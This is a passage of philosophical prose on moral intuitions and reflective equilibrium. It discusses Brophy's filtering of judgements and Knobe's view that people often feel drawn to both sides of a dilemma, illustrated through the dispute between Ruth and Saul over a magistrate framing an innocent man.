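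The method also gives Ruth no particular reason to move towards Saul. Rawls wrote, in a line Weissbord quotes, that for the purposes of his book only the views of the author and the reader count. Saul's verdict is therefore not among Ruth's starting points. Her background theories can include the fact that he holds it, but she then has to decide how reliable he is.

One remedy is to filter the judgements before they enter the process. In *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, Brophy (2009) proposes to exclude judgements whose causes tend to lead people into error, as a scientist discards readings from a faulty instrument. He holds that we can identify such judgements without arguing in a circle, by studying their psychological, social and evolutionary origins.

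Some filters are harmless. Ruth and Saul would both throw out a judgement that someone made while drunk, or one that changed with the order of the cases. Brophy's longer list also excludes judgements that favour one's own kin. It would rule out the judgement of the mother who would rescue her child before two strangers, even though no one has yet settled whether love misleads her. Brophy also holds that emotion makes some judgements less credible and others more so. To apply that to Ruth, someone has to decide whether her horror makes her judgement more or less credible. Perhaps unsurprisingly, he then uses his filtered method to defend a form of utilitarianism against objections from intuition, including the framing of an innocent man.

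Ruth's filter would probably favour her own verdict. She might exclude judgements that people made without imagining what it is like for the person killed, and she too could cite psychology. They could agree to use only the filters that both accept, but these would not rule out either verdict. Without a filter, the method tends to favour whatever morality most people in a society share.

### When the conflict is within one person

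The discussion so far has treated each intuition as belonging to one side. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that in many long-standing philosophical disputes, most people probably feel drawn to both sides. When a survey splits evenly between two answers, Knobe thinks it more likely that most respondents felt drawn to both and had to choose than that the two groups had different intuitions.

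One of his examples is an old puzzle about which of two ships is the original. An owner replaces a ship's planks one at a time, stores the old planks, and eventually builds a second ship from them. When researchers made people in 22 countries choose between the ships, each answer had substantial support nearly everywhere. When another researcher also let people answer that it makes sense to call either ship the original, most chose that. In a study of free will, most participants agreed with statements on both sides. When people judged whether someone had broken a rule by violating only its wording or only its purpose, most followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others.

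The evidence about moral dilemmas is less direct. Knobe relies on theories, such as Greene's, in which one mental process responds to an act's consequences and another to the kind of act it is. If both processes run in the same person, she should feel drawn to both answers. He calls the evidence for his view moderate, and he does not extend the view to questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether torturing innocent children is wrong. He also leaves open how much groups differ in their answers. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, had called his earlier work on that subject seriously mistaken.

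If Knobe is right about cases like the magistrate's, we can learn less from surveys of verdicts than it seems. The Chinese and American students may all have felt that it is terrible both to hang an innocent man and to let five people die. The percentages would then show which feeling prevailed after a moment's thought, and it is not clear why a philosopher who has spent years on the problem should care about that.

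It would also weaken Ruth's original argument, even if her premise is true and p would seem true to anyone whose moral faculty works properly. The opposite claim would seem true to the same people, so at least one of the two appearances would be false even though their faculty was working properly. Ruth could not settle the matter by reporting that p seems true to her. She would need a reason to trust that appearance over the other, even if Saul had never spoken.

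Knobe considers the possibility that both intuitions are sometimes true, in different senses. Saul suggested something like this when he said that the execution would be unjust and that the magistrate should order it anyway. Killoren explores a bolder idea, that in some tram cases a person has an absolute obligation to kill the one and an absolute obligation not to. If this were true of the magistrate, Ruth would be right that he must not frame the man, and Saul would be right that he must save the five. Their only mistake would be to think that the magistrate could fulfil one duty without violating another.

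If most people feel both pulls, most people who would order the execution are more like Sprigge than like Saul. They can see the injustice that Ruth sees, but have decided that something else matters more. She may still think they decided badly, but she can't explain their mistake by saying that they don't see the injustice.
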